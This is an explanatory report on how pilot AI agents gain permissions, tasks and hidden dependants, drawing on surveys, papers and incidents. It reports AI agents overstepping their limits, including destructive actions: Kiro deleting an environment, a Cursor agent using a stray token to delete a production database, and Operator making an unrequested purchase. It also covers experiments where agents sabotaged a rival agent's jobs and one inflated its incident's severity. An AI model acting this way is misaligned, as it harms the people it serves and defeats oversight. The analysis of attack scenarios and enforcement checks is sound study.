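# How a pilot AI agent grows into something others depend on, and how to detect unplanned dependence

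## What it means for a pilot agent to become something others depend on

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by choosing and using tools, with limited human involvement between steps. Organisations often try one out as a pilot, which is a trial deployment with a stated task, a few users and no promise of continued service. Some pilots stay small or end. In others, the agent gains access to more data, takes on more tasks and attracts more users, until people, programs and other agents outside the original team cannot do part of their work without it. This can happen without anyone planning it.

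### What an agent is made of

*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on finding unapproved agents on office computers, says that a chatbot answers while an agent acts. An agent acts by running in a loop. A language model produces text, and the software around the model treats part of that text as an action, such as a request to open a file. A tool carries out the action, and the software feeds the result back to the model, which produces the next action. The loop continues until the task is complete or something stops it.

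AI agents have no standard design, as *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) points out, but the same parts recur. The model interprets the request and selects the next step. Written instructions, called the system prompt, set out the agent's job. Tools are the operations the agent can run, such as querying a database or sending an email, and data sources are what those tools can read. Credentials are the secret keys or tokens that identify the agent to other systems. Those systems attach permissions to the credentials, each a technical right to read or change a particular resource. Memory is what the agent stores during one task and reads in a later one.

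*Grounding Agent Memory* (2026) describes an agent in Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a commercial product for building workplace agents, as a configuration of instructions, model, knowledge and memory, tools, and connected agents. One agent can therefore be a working part of another, and the team that runs the first may not have built the second.

Different people control these parts. A supplier may replace the model, an administrator may add a permission, and the memory changes through ordinary use. So an agent can behave differently from the one a team approved, even if nobody on the team has edited it.

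### What makes a deployment a pilot

The United States Office of Management and Budget (OMB) requires federal agencies to list their uses of AI every year, and its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) sorts those uses into four stages. A use is in pre-deployment while the agency is developing or buying it, in pilot when it runs in a limited test capacity, deployed when it actively supports the agency's work, and retired when it no longer does.

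Calling a system a pilot can change which rules apply to it. OMB's April 2025 memorandum M-25-21 requires agencies to follow minimum risk practices, including testing before deployment and an impact assessment, for AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. Pilots are exempt on four conditions. The pilot must be limited in scale and duration. The agency's chief AI officer must have certified it, and the agency must track the certification centrally. People who may come into contact with the AI should be able to opt in and out where possible, and the agency must still apply the minimum practices where practicable.

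Pilots get the exemption because they are small and short. An agent that is still labeled a pilot after its use has spread gets lighter treatment that it no longer qualifies for.

Companies work with a looser version of the same bargain. A trial in a small team can work despite rough edges, manual oversight and unclear ownership, according to ITPro's *The AI rollback nobody wants to talk about* (2026), while a wider deployment needs deeper security rules, integration work and compliance checks. Someone in another department who sees only a column of results will probably miss an odd answer that six colleagues who know the invoices would probably notice.

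In an invented example, an invoice-checking agent serves an accounts-payable team of six. It starts with two permissions, to read incoming invoices and to read purchase orders, and its task is to flag invoices that do not match an order.

After nine months, the invented agent has seven permissions, five to read and two to write, and has used four of the seven in the last 90 days. It receives 1,200 calls a week, of which 780 come from inside the team and 420, or 35 per cent, come from five callers outside it. The agent's owner, the person or team answerable for its behaviour, access and continued operation, has recorded only two of these five callers. The other three are undeclared consumers, a term engineers already use for machine-learning systems. A consumer is any agent, program, process or person that uses the agent's output. A sixth outside consumer, a month-end report, reads a file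 the agent writes but never calls the agent.

### Growth in reach, in tasks and in reliance

A pilot agent's access, the work people ask it to do, and the group that relies on it tend to grow together, and people easily confuse them. Each can grow without the other two.

Reach can grow on its own, for example when an administrator adds the invoice agent to a staff group that can open every supplier contract. The agent still checks invoices for the same six people, but it now has access that its task does not need. *CreepScope* (2026), a paper on measuring surplus access, distinguishes five kinds of authority: what a task requires now, what it will require later, what the agent has been granted, what it can reach, and what it has exercised. In the invented figures, the agent has been granted seven permissions and has exercised four of them over 90 days. The three unused permissions may be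 privilege creep, the build-up of permissions that remain usable after the need for them has ended, but the count doesn't rule out that one of them is needed for a yearly job such as closing the accounts.

*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) gives the clearest example of growth in tasks alone, a coding agent that moves from editing and testing code to pushing it to a shared repository. The model, the software around it and the list of tools stay "bit-identical", but the agent's next action changes something outside its own workspace. The invented accounts-payable team could make a similar change by asking its agent to rank invoices for payment as well as flag mismatches, for which two read permissions are enough. A mistake that once wasted five minutes of a colleague's time would then delay a supplier's payment.

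An agent's need for authority and its reach can even move in opposite directions. Zhang and Zhang note that an agent needs less authority after it replaces a networked check with a local one. The agent keeps the old permission unless somebody withdraws it.

Reliance on an agent can grow while its permissions, instructions and number of calls stay the same. This happens when someone in another department sets up the month-end report to read the agent's file. An access review would find nothing new. Zhang and Zhang propose that a monitor track the model, instructions, memory, tools, delegation, task phase and enforcement. That list is thorough for deciding whether an old authorisation still holds, but finding out who uses the output requires separate evidence.

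### The test for dependence

A consumer depends on an agent if its work stops, slows or goes wrong when the agent is absent, mistaken or changed. Each condition needs a separate check for each consumer, because the answers can differ. The hypothetical month-end report might survive the agent's absence on the 12th but fail on the 31st. If the agent wrote wrong figures, the report would repeat them with no sign of trouble. If an update renamed a column in the file, the report would break even though the agent was working correctly.

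Absence is the easiest condition to observe because outages happen without anyone arranging them. When an outage of Microsoft 365, the office software suite, left people without its Copilot assistant, one in eleven Copilot users switched to another AI tool, according to figures from the security firm CultureAI in ITPro's *Looking for workarounds*. Of those who switched, 40 per cent went to free accounts or to tools that need no account, and a third of that group typed in personal or sensitive business data. CultureAI has a commercial interest in such findings, and they concern a general assistant rather than a pilot agent, but they show how people may react when a tool they rely on becomes unavailable. They don't show how many users depended on Copilot, since the other ten in eleven may have waited, worked by hand or had no need of it that day.

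In *Designing Software for Ease of Extension and Contraction* (1979), Parnas distinguished two similar-looking relations between programs. One program "invokes" another when it calls it. It "uses" the other if, in some situations, it cannot work correctly unless a correct version of the other is available. Dependence here means something close to Parnas's "uses".

A program often depends on the programs it calls, but it can call a program without depending on it, or depend on one it never calls. If a program is required only to call another under certain conditions, it meets that requirement by making the call, even if the other program is broken. Parnas's example of dependence without a call is the interrupt handler, the routine that deals with signals that interrupt a computer's normal work. Most programs on the machine don't call this routine, but they are correct only if it is correct.

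So a caller that copies the invented agent's flags into a log nobody reads may make many of the 420 outside calls without depending on the agent at all. The month-end report may depend on the agent completely, even though it makes none of those calls.

Parnas also held that a component never needs information about how many other programs use it. This is sound design because it lets engineers add and remove users freely. But an agent built on the same principle has no list of its consumers, so somebody has to compile one.

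Dependence can be indirect. The report depends on the agent directly because it takes in the agent's output. A finance manager who uses the report to plan next month's cash depends on the agent indirectly, perhaps without having heard of it. Dependence can also be circular, for instance if one of the outside callers built supplier ratings from the agent's flags and the agent then consulted those ratings. Parnas warned that unrestrained reliance among components can produce a system in which nothing works until everything works.

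Dependence also comes in degrees. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a 2004 paper by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues that set out standard terms for the field, places system A's dependence on system B on a scale. It runs from any failure of B making A fail to B being unable to make A fail. The better a consumer can tolerate the agent's failures, the less it depends on the agent, so having a fallback, a tested way to carry on the work without the agent, reduces dependence.

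The same paper defines trust as "accepted dependence", where the judgment that a level of dependence is tolerable may be explicit, even part of a contract, or may be implicit, unthinking, or unwilling because there is no alternative. For an organisation, dependence is unplanned if nobody with authority over the agent and the affected process has assessed and accepted it. Unthinking acceptance does not count, and neither does recording who depends on the agent. The owner of the invented agent has recorded two outside callers, which shows that they exist but not whether anyone has asked what they would do without the agent.

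### A scenario from six security agencies

On 1 May 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US National Security Agency and the national cyber security centres of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom released joint guidance on agents (CISA, 2026). The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* contains that guidance, including a short story about a procurement agent that illustrates most of these distinctions. The story is an illustration, not a reported incident. Its box is headed "Scenario example" and names no organisation, although the last sentence refers to "the incident".

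An organisation puts an agent in charge of approving purchases and corresponding with suppliers. To reduce friction, it grants the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contract files. It evaluates those permissions only at deployment. Over time, other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's outputs and act on them without checking them. Then an attacker compromises a low-risk tool in the procurement agent's workflow and uses it to gain that agent's excessive privileges. The attacker can modify contracts and approve payments without triggering alerts. In this pattern, which security specialists call a confused deputy, someone gets a trusted program to do something they lack the authority to do themselves. Because the logs show a trusted agent acting under its own identity, the actions look legitimate and are detected late.

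In this scenario, the procurement agent's access is too broad from the first day and does not grow. Reliance on the agent does grow, but the agent was assessed only when it was deployed. The scenario is better evidence for the danger of broad access than for the danger of reliance, because the attacker needs the agent's permissions to alter a contract and could have altered it even if no other agent had ever read the procurement agent's output. Reliance matters after the attack. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that if one agent fully trusts another, a compromise of the second can affect the first. Shutting off a compromised agent is also a harder decision for its owner if other work stops with it.

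### Why growth is often welcome

Growth is not a fault in itself, and few managers would object to the kind that Block, the payments company, reported. Block built an agent called goose for its own software engineers. In a conference talk, *The Accidental Revolution*, Jones (2025) said that 75 per cent of engineers were saving eight to ten hours a week or more and that usage had doubled in a month. Staff in other departments began to ask whether goose could help them too. They found uses for it even though they lacked integrations with their own systems and struggled with installation commands and authentication. According to Jones, the company's leaders noticed the spread and then chose to extend goose to the whole firm. The figures are Block's own, about its own product, and hours saved measure benefit rather than what would stop without the tool.

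There is also a technical reason to expect growth. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to limit an agent to the access it needs when its required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". If nobody can predict them, it is sensible to start with narrow access and add to it. The six agencies similarly advise organisations to deploy in phases, increasing an agent's access and autonomy as operators come to understand it, though they would confine agents to low-risk tasks. They also recommend using continuous evaluation to decide when to expand an agent's scope and when to roll it back.

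Commercial pressure has the same effect. Anushree Verma, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told ITPro that firms want to move agents from trials into production in 2026, and that deployments without tangible value will be hard to sustain. A pilot that nobody outside the team wants may be closed.

Growth is a problem when nobody has assessed it. At Block, use spread first and a decision followed. Use of the invented invoice agent has also spread, but nobody has made a decision about it. The agent may be giving its outside callers excellent service, and the file may improve the month-end report, but nobody has yet asked the finance department what it would do if the file were missing on the last day of the month.

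## How an agent's access and tasks grow after approval

An agent's approval reflects its access and tasks at the time of review. Afterwards, administrators grant it more permissions, engineers connect it to new tools, and users give it other tasks. Most of these changes are small, and even an organisation that reviews new agents carefully may have no rule requiring further review as they change.

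The invented invoice-checking agent might have come by its seven permissions like this:

| Permission (invented example) | How the agent got it | Used in the last 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Read incoming invoices | Part of the original approval | Yes |
| Read purchase orders | Part of the original approval | Yes |
| Read delivery records | An administrator added it to settle one dispute | No |
| Read supplier contracts | It came with membership of a staff group | No |
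| Read supplier bank details | It came with a shared service account | No |
| Write to a shared finance folder | The owner asked for it so that the team could open results as a file | Yes |
| Write notes in the accounting system | It came with a new connector | Yes |

Several people made these changes, each for an ordinary reason, and none of them needed to see the whole list.

### Permissions that outlive a request

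Suppose a supplier insists it delivered goods the warehouse never recorded. An administrator lets the agent read delivery records so the accounts-payable team can settle the dispute. The dispute ends within two weeks, but months later the agent can still read the records.

The administrator checked the request and correctly found it reasonable. To catch the growth, somebody would have had to compare the agent's total access with its original scope, and a request for one read permission doesn't prompt anyone to do that. Removing access is even less likely to come up, because an unused permission doesn't delay anyone's work, while a person who needs access will keep asking the administrator until they get it.

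The Australian Signals Directorate's joint guidance describes a technical version of the same problem. If software checks an agent's entitlements only at start-up, it keeps applying the result after circumstances change, and an attacker can exploit the stale "allow" decision. The agencies recommend logging changes of privilege, auditing regularly for drift and putting expiry times on delegated authority. With an expiry time, access ends unless somebody asks to keep it. However, a permission the agent needs only for the annual accounts may lapse just before they are due.

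### Access inherited from a person

An agent that runs under a person's identity can gain access that no one granted it. For *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) interviewed ten AI governance practitioners and specialists at companies expanding their use of agents. They report that company agents usually run in the "user context" of whoever created them, with that person's highest level of access.

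One interviewee, who works in healthcare, said that when a colleague with clearance to see protected health information builds an agent and shares it, someone without that clearance can get the information by asking the agent.

Neither person's permissions have changed, so a review of staff access would find nothing wrong. The records system answers a request made under the cleared colleague's identity. This is the confused deputy pattern again, but without an attacker. Sharing the agent exposed the data, though doing so may have seemed no more serious than sharing a document.

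Ten interviews are enough to show that practitioners recognise this problem, but not how common it is. Elsayed and Jones both work for Credo AI, which sells AI governance software. They also draw on a survey of 370 executives, but the results they report concern the safeguards executives want and give little indication of how many agents run with their creators' access. For instance, 80.2 per cent rated automatic blocking of policy violations as critical or highly critical.

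An agent can also get access from the person who starts a task. When an engineer launches a coding agent from a work account, the agent can do whatever that account can do. No review takes place, because the organisation has already approved the engineer's access and the agent hasn't requested any of its own.

### The Kiro outage at Amazon

A disputed case from December 2025 involves this kind of inheritance. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that engineers at Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), had let the company's AI coding agent, Kiro, change a system that customers used. According to the Reuters account of that report in The Standard, the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

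According to Techzine's *AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems*, employees said that Amazon treats its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gives them the same permissions. The engineers had not needed the second person's approval that is normally required.

Amazon published a rebuttal in which it blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and said the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual action. The disruption affected one service, AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions. The company had received no customer inquiries about it. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts, and that the engineer "was using a role with broader permissions than expected".

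The newspaper also said that AI tools had been involved in a second disruption in recent months. Amazon called the claim that this event had affected AWS entirely false, and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that it took place in a part of Amazon outside AWS. Amazon's denial was therefore about where the event happened and didn't address whether it happened. Fortune (2026) later described internal documents that listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents. The reference was deleted before the meeting for which the documents were prepared. Amazon said that only one of those incidents involved AI and that AI didn't cause it. The documents cover a wider set of events and don't establish what happened in December.

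The accounts largely agree about access. The engineer's role had broader permissions than it should have, and the agent acted with that role. Amazon is right that a script running under the same role would have had the same power. But the agent may still have made a difference, since the engineer might never have chosen to delete the environment.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) goes further than either account, saying that Kiro inherited "the engineer's place in a governance process" along with the permissions, and so bypassed a two-person sign-off. Employees did say that two-person approval was normal, but Amazon said it introduced mandatory peer review for production access afterwards, so it's unclear whether the agent bypassed an existing control or the control never applied to that role. The accounts also don't explain how the role became too broad.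 The case is good evidence that an agent can inherit excessive access in a single step, but weak evidence about how access builds up over months.

### Shared service accounts

A service account is a login that belongs to a program instead of a person. Giving an agent its own takes effort. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports a survey in which half of respondents said that setting up and maintaining authentication for a typical agent takes at least a day, and 27 per cent said four days or more. An engineer in a hurry can instead give the agent an existing program's login and have it running the same afternoon.

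The agent then has every permission the account has collected, including those for programs that no longer run. When an administrator adds permissions to the account for another program, the agent gets those too, and the administrator may not know that the agent uses it. In the invented example, an agent that checks invoices gained access to supplier bank details this way. Nobody reviewed the change because the account wasn't new.

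The survey gives some idea of how common the practice is. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body, ran it online in January 2026 and received 228 responses from IT and security professionals. Aembit, a company that sells access management for AI agents, commissioned and paid for the survey and helped write the questions. When Baron and colleagues asked how organisations typically represent an agent's identity, 43 per cent said they used a shared or generic service account, 31 per cent said agents operated under a human user's identity, and 36 per cent said they gave an agent its own identity. The answers overlap because an organisation may use several methods.

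The 43 per cent is a share of organisations, so a company with one agent on a shared account counts the same as a company with fifty. In answer to a separate question, only 11 per cent of respondents said a shared account typically determines an agent's access, against 23 per cent who named the permissions of the human making the request and 18 per cent who named the agent's own permissions. Many organisations therefore have some agents on shared accounts, but few respondents described these accounts as the usual basis for access.

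Respondents also had a low opinion of their own controls. In Baron's results, 74 per cent agreed that agents often receive more access than they need, although only 21 per cent agreed strongly. Fifty-two per cent said that agents at least sometimes inherit access meant for a human or another system, and 19 per cent didn't know. These are the judgments of people who work with the systems, and nobody checked them against a count of actual permissions.

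In a second Cloud Security Alliance survey (2026), published in February and commissioned by Strata Identity, a similar share of respondents, 35 per cent, relied on shared service accounts to authenticate agents. Strata sells identity software, so it has the same commercial interest as Aembit. The similar results suggest that shared accounts are not rare, but the second survey isn't independent confirmation.

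A third survey, commissioned by Oasis Security, suggests why engineers can so freely reuse existing accounts for agents. The Cloud Security Alliance's release about the survey, *79% of IT Pros Feel Ill-Equipped to Prevent Attacks Via Non-Human Identities* (2026), reports that 78 per cent of organisations lack policies for creating AI identities. Where no policy requires an agent to have its own identity, engineers break no rule by giving it an existing one.

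### Tokens broader than their stated use

The person who creates a token for an agent or program usually has a purpose in mind, but may record it only in the token's name, or not at all. The token's permissions depend on the service that issued it.

In April 2026, an AI agent in the coding tool Cursor was doing routine work for the startup PocketOS in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it found that its credentials didn't match. According to the AI Incident Database, the agent decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider. It searched the code and found a token in a file unrelated to its task. The token was meant for managing web domains, but Railway's tokens of this type carried permission for everything.

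Wang and colleagues recount that the agent deleted PocketOS's production database and its volume-level backups in about nine seconds. The disruption to PocketOS and its customers lasted 30 hours. Railway later said that the data had been recovered and that it had patched the part of its interface involved, according to VPN Central's *Claude-powered Cursor agent deleted PocketOS production database in 9 seconds*.

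A reviewer who checked the token's stated purpose would have approved it, since managing domains is harmless enough, and the token would not have shown up in a review of the agent's permissions because nobody had given it to the agent. An agent can obtain any secret stored in a file it can read, even if the secret isn't listed among its permissions.

### New tools and connectors

A connector links an agent to another system, such as an accounting package or a calendar. A developer or administrator installs it for one purpose, but the agent may then be able to use every operation it offers. In the invented example, the team wanted the agent to check whether an invoice had been paid. The connector they installed could also write notes in the accounting system, and nobody disabled that ability.

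People tend to treat such a change as an integration job and give it to whoever handles integrations. In a hypothetical case from the Australian Signals Directorate, an organisation adds a third-party scheduling component to a customer-support agent without thoroughly reviewing its privileges. An attacker compromises the component, uses the agent's old authorisation to reach account-management functions, and moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

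A new tool can also change how the agent does its existing work. The agencies warn that agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions, so an agent might switch from a tool the team tested to a newly installed one with a more persuasive description. Some tools also load new software packages while running, so a tool can change after someone has reviewed it. The agencies recommend a list of approved tools and versions, with regular checks. That would catch a replaced version, but not an approved connector that offers more than the job requires.

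### Wording that adds tasks

An agent's work can grow through changes to its instructions alone. The owner may add a sentence to the system prompt, or a user may add a clause to a request. Neither changes the agent's permissions, and access controls generally check whether an agent may perform an operation, but not what the operation is for.

The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent that installs security patches and has broad permission to write files. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch to every machine and, "while you are at it", clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, although the request came from outside the privileged IT group. Its permissions were too broad from the start, but they caused no damage until someone worded a request that used them.

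Sometimes an agent expands its task without being asked. Wang and colleagues cite a case in which a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31 on the journalist's card. A model upgrade can also change what an agent does, even when its instructions stay the same.

A team could require approval for every edit to the system prompt, as software teams do for code. But that wouldn't cover requests from users, who may send hundreds a week and have good reason to phrase them as they like.

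### The study of 695 agent incidents

The Kiro and egg cases both come from a larger collection by Wang and colleagues, who set out to classify how interactions between people and AI agents fail and to see how the failures differ when agents act with more autonomy.

The initial search covered two public collections of AI incidents as of 17 June 2026, the AIAAIC repository with 2,249 records and the AI Incident Database with 1,505. It looked for incidents involving any of 98 agent products, incidents the collections had tagged as "agentic", and titles containing "agent" or "bot". It returned 979 records, or 950 after duplicates were removed.

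Two of the researchers then checked the candidates against the underlying news reports. They excluded 135 because the system was not an agent, 52 because no failure or harm had occurred, and 68 because the failure did not arise between an agent and the people using or encountering it. That left 695. To estimate how many incidents the search had missed, they examined a random 280 of the 2,775 records it had not selected and found 23 that belonged in the study. If that proportion holds for all 2,775, the search missed about 228 incidents, roughly a quarter of all those that qualified.

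The researchers identified 12 kinds of failure from the reports, and an incident could belong to more than one. They also classified the agent's autonomy in each incident as low if the user was involved in each contribution the agent made, and high if the agent led the work while the user delegated, approved or watched. There were 453 low-autonomy incidents and 242 high-autonomy ones.

One of the 12 kinds is "overextension of delegated authority", in which permissions or decisions that users handed over for one purpose gradually extend to broader activities. Wang and colleagues found it in 44 incidents, about 6 per cent of the total. In 16 of these, autonomy was low and the overextension usually took the form of disclosure. Microsoft Copilot, for example, kept returning cached material from more than 20,000 code repositories after their owners had made them private. In the other 28, autonomy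 was high and the overextension appeared in the agent's actions. Wang and colleagues placed the Kiro case in this group.

The egg purchase falls under a different heading, "boundary violation", which covers an agent going beyond what the user understood they had delegated in the current task. This category has 261 incidents. A boundary violation can happen in a single exchange, while overextension requires a permission that somebody granted earlier and that still works. Overextension is the smaller category, but it is more relevant to anyone managing an agent over months.

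Overextension appears in 11.6 per cent of the high-autonomy incidents and 3.5 per cent of the low-autonomy ones, but these figures don't show that high autonomy triples the risk, and Wang and colleagues don't claim that they do. Calculating a failure rate requires a count of all the agents in use, or of all the tasks they performed, and nobody has that count. Public collections contain what journalists and volunteers noticed, so they may over-represent severe outcomes, consumer products and English-language news. Most of the high-autonomy incidents are also recent, which makes it hard to separate the effect of autonomy from changes in the products and in what reporters find interesting.

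The collection has especially few cases in which access grew without causing harm, which are the cases organisations would most like to know about. A company that finds a surplus permission and removes it has no reason to tell a newspaper. The study's rules would also exclude the invented invoice agent, because its access has grown without causing harm. The 44 incidents show that the problem exists and what harm it can cause, but not how often it occurs.

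### Permitted by the platform, outside the assignment

Each of the routes above widens the gap between what an agent's software allows and the work people have given it. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026) defines this gap formally. P is the set of actions the platform permits, and D is the subset that the agent's instructions assign. A violation is an action in P but outside D that changes something. The human equivalent is an engineer restarting another team's service without being asked, even though no control prevented it.

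New permissions, inherited access, shared accounts, broad tokens and connectors all enlarge P, even if nobody enlarges D. Kanchi argues that some gap between the two is unavoidable because organisations grant permissions by role and change them slowly, while assignments can change every hour.

Kanchi ran experiments to test whether agents would use access that went beyond their assigned work. The main one simulated a software release system shared by two agents running on the same model. Each agent's written instructions named the release it was responsible for, and both agents needed the same limited pool of machines before a deadline. Their technical role let either agent cancel or restart the other's jobs, and the simulation recorded any such action.

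The experiment varied three things: whether the agents' reward was independent or competitive, whether the list of possible actions shown to an agent included actions on the other agent's release, and whether the text stated the consequence of such an action. The tool for performing these actions was available even when the list left them out. Under the competitive reward, an agent received 50 points plus half the difference between its own score and its rival's. An agent scoring 0 against a rival's 100 would get nothing, but if it ruined the rival's release, both would score 0 and it would get 50 points.

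Each of the eight combinations ran 52 times on each of three models. The table gives the number of runs in which one agent interfered with the other's release.

| Reward | Other agent's actions listed? | Consequence stated? | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either | No | Either | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent | Yes | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent | Yes | Yes | 0 | 3 | 6 |
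| Competitive | Yes | No | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Competitive | Yes | Yes | 18 | 52 | 48 |

The permissions were identical in every row, so permission alone can't explain the differences. Listing the action had a large effect. Stating its consequence under competitive reward raised the count for all three models, but competition without a stated consequence had a statistically clear effect only on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

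Interference probably doesn't require the action to be listed. In an earlier, smaller test that used a queue of security incidents, GLM-5 interfered in one of ten runs when the action was unlisted. In the main experiment, GLM-5 returned empty text in 28 to 35 per cent of its calls in the unlisted conditions, so some of its zero results may reflect a failure to respond.

A developer might see it as a convenience to change a connector's tool so that it displays every job in a project instead of only the agent's own. The change alters no permissions, and no access system records a refusal. Yet in these experiments, such a change combined with competition or a stated payoff was enough to make agents use a permission they had otherwise left unused. The invented invoice agent has no rival and no score to protect, so it is closer to the rows with few or no violations.

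The newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, never interfered in a combined 100 runs, including tests in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5 did so nine times out of ten. But about 88 per cent of the explanations they gave mentioned harm or fairness, and only about 28 per cent mentioned whose job it was. A model that avoids hurting a colleague's work might still use a surplus permission when it thinks no one would be harmed, for example by reading supplier contracts it doesn't need, though the experiments didn't test this.

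Kanchi also tested two ways of enforcing assignments, in a version of the security queue where both agents could finish on time. One was a fixed rule that blocked any action on a resource outside the agent's assignment, and the other was a second AI model that checked each action before it ran. Without either defence, Claude Sonnet 4.5 interfered in 27 of 40 runs and DeepSeek in 24. The other agent missed a deadline it could have met in 15 of the Claude runs and 14 of the DeepSeek runs. With either defence, interference fell to zero and at most one deadline was missed. That deadline was missed because an agent exaggerated the severity of its own incident to move ahead in the queue. Neither defence could detect this, because the incident was assigned to that agent.

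The fixed rule added no delay and no model calls, which seems to conflict with Kanchi's view that organisations can't match permissions to individual tasks at scale. The rule worked because the simulation had only two agents and a clean written record of who was responsible for what. In a real organisation, keeping such a record is most of the difficulty. The record for the invented invoice agent still describes a program that reads invoices and purchase orders for six people.

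## How other agents, programs and people come to rely on the agent

The record also leaves out most of the agent's consumers. An administrator or engineer usually has to act before an agent gains a permission, and some system records that action. But a new consumer can start using the agent's output without asking anyone, and the owner may not find out until something breaks.

### How the month-end report came to need the agent's file

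In the invented example, the agent writes its results to a file in a shared folder that everyone in the finance department can open. In the third month, the analyst who compiles the month-end report found the file. Until then, the analyst had emailed the accounts-payable team for a list of disputed invoices and waited a day or two for a clerk to type it up. The file had the same information and was always available, so the analyst began copying figures from it. Two months later, the analyst wrote a short script that reads the file on the last night of the month. The accounts-payable team noticed that the emails had stopped, but not that the analyst was now using the file.

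The clerk who used to type the list has moved to another job, and nobody else has learned which invoices belong on it. If the file went missing now, the analyst could send the old email again, but no one could answer it quickly.

Each of these people acted sensibly. The dependence became serious when the clerk stopped getting requests and the old method lapsed, which nobody had decided should happen.

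### Undeclared consumers

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) describes this pattern, based on experience at Google. Teams often make a model's predictions widely accessible, either while the model runs or by writing them to files or logs. Without access controls, other systems may silently use those predictions as input. The paper calls these systems undeclared consumers.

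Sculley and colleagues warned that undeclared consumers make even improvements to a model expensive and risky, because a change will probably affect systems that the model's engineers don't know about. Undeclared consumers can also create circular dependence that nobody has mapped, which Sculley and colleagues call a hidden feedback loop.

According to Sculley and colleagues, this happens because, without barriers, engineers use whatever signal is most convenient, particularly under deadline pressure. The paper suggests access restrictions or strict service-level agreements as barriers. The finance folder in the invented example had neither, though restricting access would have left the analyst still waiting two days for a list.

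No published study appears to have measured how often AI agents acquire undeclared consumers. The closest large study, *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), combines 20 interviews with a survey of 306 practitioners, but it covers how teams build, evaluate and run their agents. A survey of owners would also miss any consumers the owners don't know about.

### When the consumer is another agent

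The consumers Sculley and colleagues had in mind exist because an engineer wrote code. The engineer may remember writing it, and a colleague could find it. But an agent can find and call another agent in the middle of a task, with no engineer involved.

*AI Agent Discovery* (2026), an Internet-Draft (a working document that can lead to an internet standard), describes two ways an agent may find other agents and tools. The agent may learn about them before a task begins, for example from a local file, or search for them during the task, when it meets a need that nobody foresaw. Searching is then one more action in the agent's loop, alongside calling a tool.

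An agent has to be listed somewhere for the search to succeed. The Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol, which agents use to communicate, standardises a description called an Agent Card. The card gives an agent's name, provider, capabilities and the address where others can reach it. Google Cloud's *Call an agent using its registry A2A endpoint* describes how a caller looks up the address in a registry and then sends its request. The caller needs one access role to view the registry and further permission to make the call, so administrators keep some control over who can use a listed agent. But an administrator who grants that access has no particular reason to ask which business processes will come to need the agent's answers.

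Suppose the owner of the invented invoice agent listed it as an agent that checks invoices against purchase orders. An expenses agent in another department, given an unusual hotel bill, could find the listing and call the invoice agent. The next week it might call the invoice agent again or pick a different tool, so a list of consumers could be wrong within days. The owner of the expenses agent may not know about the calls either, whereas the analyst at least knew that the month-end script relied on the invoice agent.

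Agents can also become consumers of another agent's output just by reading it. In *Building effective human-agent teams* (2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes its own working practices. New communication channels are open to the whole company by default, within set security boundaries, and staff write notes so that agents can find them, because agents are "a primary consumer of team documentation". Agents read material from other teams and sometimes start further agents to handle specific tasks. The article promotes an Anthropic product for this way of working, and the benefits it describes are plausible, such as agents no longer proposing projects that were already dropped in a meeting. However, an agent in such a workplace can base its work on a status message that another agent posted for its own team, even if the two teams never speak.

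### Reliance on behaviour nobody promised

Hyrum's law is the software engineers' rule of thumb that, with enough users, somebody will depend on every observable behaviour of a system, whatever its documentation promises. It is named after Hyrum Wright, a Google engineer who found that even very simple changes to widely used code caused failures in distant systems. The invented agent's six outside consumers are too few for the law to apply in full, but each can still rely on some behaviour that the agent's owner never thought of as a commitment.

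The month-end script might read each amount from the fourth column of the file. It might also run at six in the morning because the file has always appeared by five. If a new check delayed the file until half past six, the script would read the previous day's version and finish without an error message.

People also come to rely on how an agent words its notes. Suppose the invoice agent usually writes "possible mismatch" for small differences and "mismatch" for large ones, and a buyer in another department reads only the notes without the word "possible". After a model upgrade, the agent writes more cautiously and adds "possible" to all its notes. The buyer stops reading them, although the agent's judgments are as good as before.

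Consumers can come to rely even on an agent's mistakes. Sculley and colleagues describe a model that adapts to a badly calibrated input signal, then gets worse when someone corrects the signal without notice. In the invented example, suppose the agent wrongly flags about 30 invoices a month from a supplier that rounds its tax differently. The analyst notices and has the script subtract 30 from the total, so in a month with 200 flags the report correctly shows 170 disputed invoices. When the owner fixes the rounding error, the agent produces 170 correct flags, but the script still subtracts 30 and the report shows 140.

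Sculley and colleagues warn that when engineers stack corrections like this, improving any single part can make the whole system worse. One remedy they describe is to give consumers a frozen version of the signal until someone has vetted the new one, but the frozen version can go stale and someone has to maintain several versions. An agent's owner could freeze a file layout fairly easily, but freezing the agent's judgment is harder if a supplier controls the model.

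A consumer that is itself an agent would probably cope with some changes that stop a script, such as a renamed column. But it could also misinterpret the column and carry on, which may be worse than stopping.

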